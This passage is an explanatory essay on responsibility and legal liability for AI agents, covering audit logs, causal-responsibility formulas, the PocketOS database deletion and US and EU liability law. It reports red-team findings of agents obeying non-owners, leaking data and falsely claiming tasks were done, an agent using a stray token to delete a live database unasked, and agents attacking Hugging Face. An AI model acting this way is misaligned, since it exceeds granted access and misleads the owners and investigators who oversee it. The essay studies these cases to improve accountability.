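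A delegation record is most useful when software can enforce it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as a folder or a database, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a report. Ordinary software can reliably keep an agent out of a folder. Limits on tasks are harder to turn into exact rules, and if they are written in plain English, a language model may misread them or ignore them after an attack. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into formal access rules, which the user then checks. This would work for the coffee-machine shop's payment system, but an access rule cannot stop the agent from writing "we'll refund you" in a chat. To prevent that, the shop needs a check on messages before they are sent, such as the approval setting its manager left off.

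Chan and colleagues point out that a system for reviewing an agent's actions can also log who approved what, but not whether the approver read the request.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records to cover the agent's whole run. They imagine several add-on "skills" that each pass a safety review but break regulations when an agent combines them. Separate records for each skill would show nothing wrong. They argue records should make each party's causal contribution measurable, let investigators trace it through the run, and be available while the agent is still working so someone can step in.

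### Why an agent's own report is not enough

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also message it. Some agents followed these other people's instructions or disclosed sensitive information to them. Some were also vulnerable to people posing as their owners.

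In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed otherwise. One said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Another disabled its own email program to keep a secret, without reliably checking that the secret had been deleted. The researchers judged that the agents could carry out limited tasks on their own but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to their owners.

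The study searched for weaknesses, so it does not show how often agents fail in these ways. It also describes attempts that the agents resisted. But a single false report of this kind could mislead an investigator. The agents could also edit every file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. Logs should therefore come from systems the agent cannot change, such as the email server or the payment system, and should record the verified account behind each instruction rather than a display name.

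### The cost to privacy

Records that identify an agent's owner can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. A log of the services an agent uses would help an attacker choose targets and decide where to plant malicious instructions. A site can easily lose control of such records, as Moltbook's exposed database shows.

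Binding an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only in certain circumstances, much as internet providers share information about customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask for the name, and on what grounds. Wikipedia already uses a milder version, in which a bot's page names the operator's account but not the person behind it. Editors can use the account to complain or to block the bot, but it is not enough for somebody who wants to sue.

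South and colleagues also acknowledge that if one company, such as Google, verifies every token in their proposal, it can track which services a person's agents use. They suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only the necessary facts, such as that a real person is behind the agent. These protections would add complexity.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find an agent's owner after an incident without registering every agent in advance. It relies on "canaries", distinctive content that the agent reads and the company running its model can later use to identify the account. A canary based on specific wording worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade it. For malicious owners, the paper proposes canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrase. Removing them also makes the agent worse at its task.

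This is probably a better balance for most agents than a public register, because it exposes an owner only when there is a reason to look. The vendor would still have to search what its customers' agents have read, so somebody would have to control when it may do that. This approach also doesn't help with an agent that runs on its owner's computer with a freely downloadable model, because there is no vendor to ask.

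### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Even a complete log may be too long for a person to read. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI models could read it instead. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best of their three methods identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were also too inaccurate for practical use.

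Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are only a baseline. In August 2026, *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) still cited them for methods that have a model judge the log, but it also described newer methods that change a step and replay the run. A replay can show whether the failure would still have happened with that step changed, which reading the log cannot.

Du and Chen add protection against tampering. Their system, Audita, works as follows:

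1. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, cites the earlier messages it acts on, and states the change its author intends to make.
2. A shared log stores the messages in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.
3. After an incident, the system drops commands whose effects never contributed to the harm.
4. It gives each remaining contributor a grade, based on how close their acts came to being decisive.
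5. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
6. It reports separately on duty, breach, causation and harm. It can therefore find that an agent broke a rule but that this made no difference.

Audita made about a third as many errors as the standard method when assigning responsibility in systems of language models solving school mathematics problems. Du and Chen also built a test from the patterns in public records of robot accidents. Audita correctly recovered the responsibility they had planted and blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas model judges always blamed someone. Forged log entries did not change its verdicts. These results are strong, but planted causes are neater than real ones, and many deployments would not meet the assumptions behind the guarantees.

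An exact replay requires control over the model and its settings. Most commercial agents run on another company's model, so Audita can provide only statistical evidence from repeated runs. Audita also requires that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a store of software packages, which an audit of their official messages would have missed. Signing keys must also be secure, because the log would name the wrong author if someone stole one.

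Du and Chen show that malicious agents can make an innocent agent a genuine cause of harm by agreeing to do the harm whenever they receive a message from it. Audita therefore finds a party culpable only if it both caused the harm and breached a duty registered beforehand. This protects agents and people who follow the rules, but it could also excuse reckless conduct that nobody had thought to forbid.

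### Degrees of responsibility

Audita's grades come from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). People often test whether something caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test gives an odd answer when a candidate wins an election 11–0. No voter seems to have caused the victory, since changing any one vote would make no difference.

Chockler and Halpern allow the investigator to change other facts first. A vote is a cause if it would have been decisive in some suitable variation on what happened. The contributor's degree of responsibility is

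1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the contributor's act becomes decisive. If the act is not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

In the 11–0 election, a voter's choice would be decisive only if five of the others switched sides, making the result 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, *k* is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so each has a degree of 1, while the five losing voters have a degree of 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

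There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a survey of social science research, describes an experiment in which groups had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple test of whether each person's answer had made the difference or a measure of how far off each answer was. The measure is therefore a reasonable model of how people assign responsibility, though their judgements can be wrong.

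The result also depends on how the investigator describes the case. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the investigator may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses. If the investigator rules this out because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2. Two careful investigators could therefore agree on every fact about an incident and still calculate different degrees.

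### One case with two answers

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its files. The platform team (P) grants the agent broad access to customer records. A user (U) carelessly tells it to delete anything old, and the developer (D) has left a flaw that makes the model treat archived records as rubbish. The agent deletes records the company needs. This harm required P's grant of access, and with that access, either U's instruction or D's flaw would have been enough to cause it.

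The degrees of responsibility follow in three steps:

- **P:** Without broad access there is no harm, so P is already decisive. *k* = 0 and the degree is 1.
- **U:** Without the careless instruction, the flaw still causes the harm. If we first remove the flaw, the instruction becomes decisive. *k* = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
- **D:** By the same reasoning, we must first remove the careless instruction. *k* = 1 and the degree is 1/2.

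The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, divides a fixed total instead. Imagine that the contributions arrive one at a time, and give the whole outcome to the one that completes the harm. Then average over every possible order. For *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(*i* and those before it) − *v*(those before it)],

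where *v* is 1 if a set of contributions is enough for the harm and 0 if it is not. With three contributors there are 3! = 6 orders:

| Order of arrival | Contribution that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| P, U, D | U |
| P, D, U | D |
| U, P, D | P |
| D, P, U | P |
| U, D, P | P |
| D, U, P | P |

P completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. U and D each complete it in one, so each has a share of 1/6.

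| Contributor | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2/3 |
| U | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

U's degree is half of P's, but its Shapley share is only a quarter of P's. The degree depends on the fewest changes that would make U decisive, which is one. The Shapley share depends on how many of the possible orders have U completing the harm, and U does so only when it arrives after P and before D. The two measures also differ in the elections. In the 6–5 election all six winning votes were necessary, so each winning voter has a degree of 1 but a share of 1/6. In the 11–0 election each voter has a degree of 1/6 and a share of 1/11.

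The degree is therefore more useful for deciding whose conduct to examine, since it does not fall when more necessary contributors are added. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a fixed bill. If replacing the records cost 6,000 euros, P would pay 4,000 and the others 1,000 each, though a court may split damages differently. Requiring responsibility to add up to 1, as the Accountability Horizon theorem does, means measuring it in shares rather than degrees.

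Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution gives a third answer. A party's contribution is the probability of harm with its decisions minus the probability without them. Removing P's decisions reduces the probability from 1 to 0, but removing only U's or only D's leaves it at 1, so P's contribution is 1 and the others' is 0. Hu and colleagues want their method to prevent people from escaping responsibility for harm they foreseeably contributed to, but here the user and the developer could each escape it by pointing to the other.

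The NESS test, which lawyers use, avoids this mistake. It counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Broad access and the careless instruction are sufficient together but not alone, so the instruction is a cause. The flaw is a cause for the same reason. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definition.

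### Degrees of blame

A person's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. To calculate it, we multiply the degree of responsibility in each situation the person considered possible by the probability they gave that situation, then add up the results.

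Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks. None of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman who fired them has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If all ten thought they had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Now suppose the user in the invented case thought there was a 20% chance that the agent had broad access and, independently, a 10% chance that the model had the flaw. With broad access and no flaw, the user's degree of responsibility would be 1. With both it would be 1/2, and without broad access it would be 0. The degree of blame is

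0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.19.

If the user had learned from the settings page that the agent had broad access, the 0.2 would rise to 1 and the degree of blame to 0.95. The user's degree of responsibility would still be 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what someone should have known instead of what they actually believed. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug may have been unaware of its side effects, but a court could decide that she should have looked them up. The formula does not determine which beliefs to use, and this choice is often the main point of disagreement.

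Degree of blame also leaves out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. A driver who races past a school for fun, with a 1% chance of hitting a child, would have a degree of blame of only about 0.01, and so would an ambulance driver who took the same risk to save a patient.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a programming tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it came across a login credential that did not match. It looked for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company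 that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit its tokens and that the deletion had also destroyed the backups, leaving PocketOS with a copy three months old. Railway's Abdelwahab disputes both points in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, but PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. The backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere. Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both companies as saying that the data came back within 30 minutes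 of Railway's chief executive getting involved. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday.

Crane was therefore wrong about the backups, but the disagreement about tokens is harder to settle. Abdelwahab says most of Railway's tokens differ in where they work, such as one workspace or one project, not in what their holders may do there. Crane had created his token to manage web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live service, a narrower token might still have allowed the deletion. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which token to choose.

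The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than Crane suggests. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted was about git, a program for tracking changes to code, and did not mention hosting companies. The agent also gave its explanation only after Crane asked for one. A log showing what the agent had read and which of Cursor's safeguards were on would be more useful.

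A delegation record might have prevented the deletion, but only if Railway had required one. Railway's system accepted the token from the agent as it would have from one of PocketOS's own scripts, because a token like this works for whoever holds it. A separate credential for test work would not have helped while Railway still accepted the token the agent had found.

### Duty, foresight and fault

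Suppose the deletion had four causes: PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it, Anthropic's model chose to delete the volume, Cursor's software ran the command, and Railway's interface deleted the volume with no chance to undo it. If removing any one of these would have prevented the harm, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and, by symmetry, a Shapley share of 1/4.

The shares change if we describe the same facts in more detail. Railway's part could count as three causes: no confirmation step, no undo, and an unclear choice of tokens. If all three were necessary, there would be six causes with a share of 1/6 each, and Railway's total would rise from 1/4 to 1/2. An investigator who uses Shapley shares should therefore decide first whether to count parties or acts. Audita avoids this problem by giving each party the highest grade any of its acts receives.

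The investigator must also define the harm. The data loss was temporary. If the harm was a weekend without bookings, its causes also include PocketOS's lack of its own recent backup and the time it took to start the recovery.

None of these calculations takes account of what each party was supposed to do, what it could have foreseen, or whether it had a good reason for what it did:

| Party | Duty | Evidence about foresight | Possible precaution |
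|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Protect its customers' bookings and supervise its agent | Crane did not know the token could delete data, but Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups | Keep tokens away from the agent and a recent backup elsewhere |
| Railway | Keep data safe and explain what its tokens allow | Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion | Give the programming interface the same delay, as it did within days |
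| Cursor | Provide the safeguards it advertises | Crane lists earlier cases in which its agents ignored instructions | Block the command or require approval, if its software could have recognised the danger |
| Anthropic | Train its model to avoid destructive guesses | Destructive mistakes by agents were a known risk | Unclear without evidence about the model's training and tests |

The case against Railway is the best documented, partly because the company published its own account. Railway had recognised the danger of accidental deletion in one part of its product but left that danger in place in another. Most customers' scripts would work just as well if deleted data remained recoverable for two days, which weakens the possible defence that scripts rely on Railway's interface to carry out valid commands at once. Railway was also encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service,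 which made accidental deletions easier to foresee.

PocketOS seems partly at fault too. It gave an agent access to files that contained a powerful token, and it relied on backups that, according to its host's documentation, a deletion would destroy. It has a better excuse for not knowing what the token could do, since Railway admits that the choice was unclear. The published accounts are not enough to determine whether Cursor or Anthropic was at fault. They include neither company's side, although ABC News had asked both for comment. The agent caused the deletion, but it is not an appropriate target for blame.

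Hu and colleagues try to include foresight by multiplying each party's causal contribution by 1 if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and by 0 if it could not. They assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that had the power to close the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes. But all four companies could probably have foreseen that an agent might delete something important, so this test would again treat them alike, even if one had already fixed the problem elsewhere in its product and another knew only that such accidents happen. An investigator could give Railway's failure more weight, but choosing the weight would itself be a judgement about fault.

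## Working out who is legally liable

The coffee-machine shop's customer needs only a legal rule that makes somebody pay, not proof that anybody deserves blame. His best first option is normally a contract claim against the shop, because he dealt with it directly and such claims rarely require proof of fault. Someone who had no dealings with the shop would have to rely on negligence or product liability. Regulators and prosecutors can act whether or not a victim sues. Rules differ between countries, so a ruling in one does not bind judges elsewhere, though it shows how they might reason.

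### Contract

A claimant suing for breach of contract must prove that he had an agreement with the defendant, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused him a loss. If the refund promise became part of the agreement, the manager's careful testing of the agent is no defence.

US law largely rules out the argument that the shop isn't bound because no person made the promise. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts that software makes without a person's review, including contracts between two programs that nobody on either side knows about. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the party that would be bound. A shop that has put an agent in charge of its customer service would find it hard to argue that the agent's messages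 were not the shop's own.

A party can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. This rule is harder to apply when a program makes the contract, because a program knows nothing. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a program had sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times the going rate after a fault at the exchange. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades. This approach suits software that follows fixed rules. The operator of a language model writes only general instructions, so what she knew when she wrote them may have little to do with an offer the model generates months later.

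A customer who tricks an agent is in a weaker position than the coffee-machine customer, who played no trick. In December 2023 a visitor got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. No court ruled on the exchange, but he would have struggled to show that he took the offer seriously.

### What terms of service can shift

Companies use contracts to pass responsibility to whoever uses their AI systems. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to check output before relying on it. It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, and required business users to cover certain claims by third parties. Moltbook's March 2026 terms make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

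Clauses that cap a supplier's liability are most effective between businesses. Suppose a company pays 240 dollars a year for an agent that causes it to lose 50,000 dollars. If the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the company could recover at most 240 dollars, even if the supplier was plainly at fault.

These clauses work much less well against outsiders. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a warning by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that they do not bind consumers or regulators. Courts may also look closely at a disclaimer by a party that in practice designed or controlled the agent. If the shop had agreed to bear every loss from its agent, the customer could still sue the shop, but the shop could not recover the money from the software firm. A deployer should therefore check its supplier's terms for losses it will have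 to bear or insure against.

### Agency and employer liability

When a human salesperson makes a promise without permission, her employer may still have to honour it if the employer's own conduct led the customer to believe she had authority. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Neither rule covers AI agents as such, because in US law an "agent" has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. A program cannot agree to anything or hold rights and duties, so the Restatement treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it.

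For promises, this makes little difference to the claimant. An instrument's message counts as its user's message, and the user would find it harder to argue that an instrument exceeded its authority than that an employee did.

Liability for an accident can depend heavily on whether a person or an AI system caused it. If a human assistant carelessly deletes a client's files, the client has to prove only that the assistant was careless, and the employer pays. If an AI agent deletes them, there is no careless employee for the company to be liable for, so the client must prove that somebody was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. The company may be able to show that nobody was. A company can thus reduce its liability by replacing a person with software, unless a court extends the rule on employers' liability to cover AI agents or a legislature changes it.

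In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, the alleged "agent" is the software company Workday, not its program. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 the judge let Mobley's main claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday. The ruling fits the traditional definition of an agent. It matters because a vendor may be directly liable for a decision that its customer would once have made.

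In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. As late as June 2026, PYMNTS cited the case as an example of claims that a court had allowed to proceed.

### Negligence

A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant, but must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence claims, but they make an exception for some careless statements.

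*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) used that exception. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the real rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the discount and, as the tribunal understood its defence, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

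The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812 with interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this do not bind other courts, but the reasoning would help the coffee-machine customer if his contract claim failed.

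In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar defence in a case about false statements in Google's AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and held the company liable.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove every part of his case, and the defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that another person was at fault. If the shop's manager had tested the agent thoroughly and found nothing wrong, AB 316 would not make her negligent.

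Claimants therefore still have to find evidence of carelessness, most of which the defendant holds. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output unless the company disproved it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. In Europe, each country's own law still governs negligence claims over AI.

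### Product liability and *Benavides v. Tesla*

A claimant in a product liability case has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the US, the defect can be in the product's manufacture, its design or its warnings. Product liability is awkward to apply to AI agents because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a bad output may come from a design that is reasonable overall. Claimants are still trying to use product liability, and PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has used it against OpenAI.

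The best-known verdict so far came in August 2025 and concerned a Tesla crash. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Model S with its Autopilot system switched on in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. WSHB, a law firm that usually acts for defendants, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

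The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or cut the sums, which Newsio (2025) sets out:

| | Jury's verdict | Tesla's fallback request |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for all losses | $129 million | $69 million at most |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million | $23 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million | None, or a capped amount |
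| Total for Tesla | $242.6 million | $23 million without punitive damages |

The jury's percentages reflect how badly it thought each party had behaved, not how much each caused the crash. If McGee had watched the road, there would have been no crash, and the claimants argued that a better system would also have prevented it. On that view each party was decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of one half.

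They also do not show who pays. In Florida each defendant normally pays only its own percentage of the compensation, so the claimants could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. But punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that sides with Tesla. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible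 enough to deserve punitive damages.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on the full compensation of $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged. The limit would help Tesla only if the court applied it to Tesla's own $42.6 million share, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million and reduce the total to roughly $170 million.

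Punitive damages are also hard to predict. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court barred them in a lawsuit over another fatal Tesla crash from 2019. According to *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025), the driver's widow had not shown that the company likely knew its self-driving feature would cause death or serious injury.

### Europe's new product rules

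The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The revised directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, wherever it runs. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault.

Several provisions deal with the difficulties that AI creates:

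- A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product is still under its control.
- A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the defendant refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
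- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. This could include the company that trained the model inside an agent.

Where several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must then divide the cost among themselves. None of them can exclude this liability by contract.

The directive, however, allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs could have a claim. PocketOS would have no claim because it is a company and lost business data, and the coffee-machine customer would have none because the loss was purely financial.

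A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict or remove this defence. The defence will probably matter when agents behave in ways nobody has seen before. But a developer who knows that its agents sometimes take destructive shortcuts would struggle to use it when an agent takes another.

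### Strict liability for developers

Because a claimant under the directive must still prove a defect, some legal scholars want developers to be liable for certain harms even if the system had no defect and everyone took care. The keeper of a tiger may be liable in the same way if it escapes and hurts someone.

One practical argument for strict liability is that a victim, who knows far less than the developer about how the system works, would not have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would also compensate victims when there is a responsibility gap.

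In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell gave another reason for strict liability. Negligence law gives companies a reason to be careful, but no reason to do less of something that remains dangerous even with care. Suppose an agent earns its developer 200 euros per customer each year, but causes outsiders an average of 300 euros in harm over the same period, even with reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care pays for none of that harm and keeps selling. Under strict liability, it loses 100 euros per customer, so it has to improve the agent, raise the price or stop selling it.

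The same calculation can go wrong when a system also benefits outsiders. If each copy of a medical system prevented 1,000 euros of harm to patients and caused 300 euros of harm, patients would be better off with it. But a developer that earned 200 euros per copy and had to pay 300 for the harm would withdraw it.

Another difficulty is that the developer of a general-purpose model does not control the instructions, passwords or permissions that a customer gives it. If the developer paid for all the harm, a company like PocketOS would have less reason to keep powerful tokens away from its agent. A court could reduce compensation when a deployer was careless, but it would then still have to decide whether the deployer had taken reasonable care. Freely downloadable models pose a harder problem, because thousands of people may have modified one and its developer may earn nothing from it.

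Very large harms weaken the deterrent too, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases, set high enough to reflect the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that legal changes could make AI companies responsible for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that the most serious gaps are in the law on model developers.

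*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to vary the liability rule with the type of AI system. They borrow from medieval English law on animals, classifying systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. A system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An openly shared model that many people have modified is like a fox, which society mostly tolerates, and dangerous agents that nobody controls are like wolves.

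The scheme helps in choosing a rule, but if "wolf" came to mean an animal without an owner, a developer could benefit from losing control of its system. Farrar gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of a wolf, but OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and could be sued.

The case for strict liability is strongest when a developer tests a dangerous system on its own computers, because no deployer or user shares control and outsiders get little in return for the risk. The case is weaker for an ordinary model that other businesses use in ways its developer cannot see. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but that doctrine mainly concerns physical harm, so a legislature would probably have to extend it to cover cyberattacks.

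### Duties under the EU's AI Act

A regulator can enforce duties before anyone suffers harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides them between the "provider", who develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it professionally. The division is most detailed for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants:

| | Provider | Deployer |
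|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage the risks, test the system and show that it meets the rules | Use it according to the provider's instructions |
| Supervision | Design it so that people can oversee it | Appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logging and keep technical documents | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct or withdraw it and report serious incidents | Stop using it if it poses a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |

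A deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. It can also become one by using a general system for a high-risk purpose. A shop that told its AI customer service agent to start ranking job applicants might therefore take on a provider's duties without expecting to.

The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its rules for makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The duty to build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties in the table were due to apply on the same day, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

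Breaking these duties can lead to fines, but the Act does not give victims a right to compensation. A breach can still help victims claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question.

### The FTC and the "rogue" agent

The US has no comparable federal law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead applies a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". It also reports him saying that when companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the records later showed that the system had followed its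 instructions.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, infers that companies will in practice need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. But the remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out. They also fit some incidents badly, such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were breaking OpenAI's instructions. The better reason to hold a company liable in such a case is that it created a risk it could have foreseen, which applies whether or not the agent followed instructions.

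In 2024, when Ferguson was an FTC commissioner but not yet its chair, he opposed the agency's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In his view, the maker of a product with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of AI. Even so, Zweifel-Keegan reports that by early October the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

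### California's suit against OpenAI

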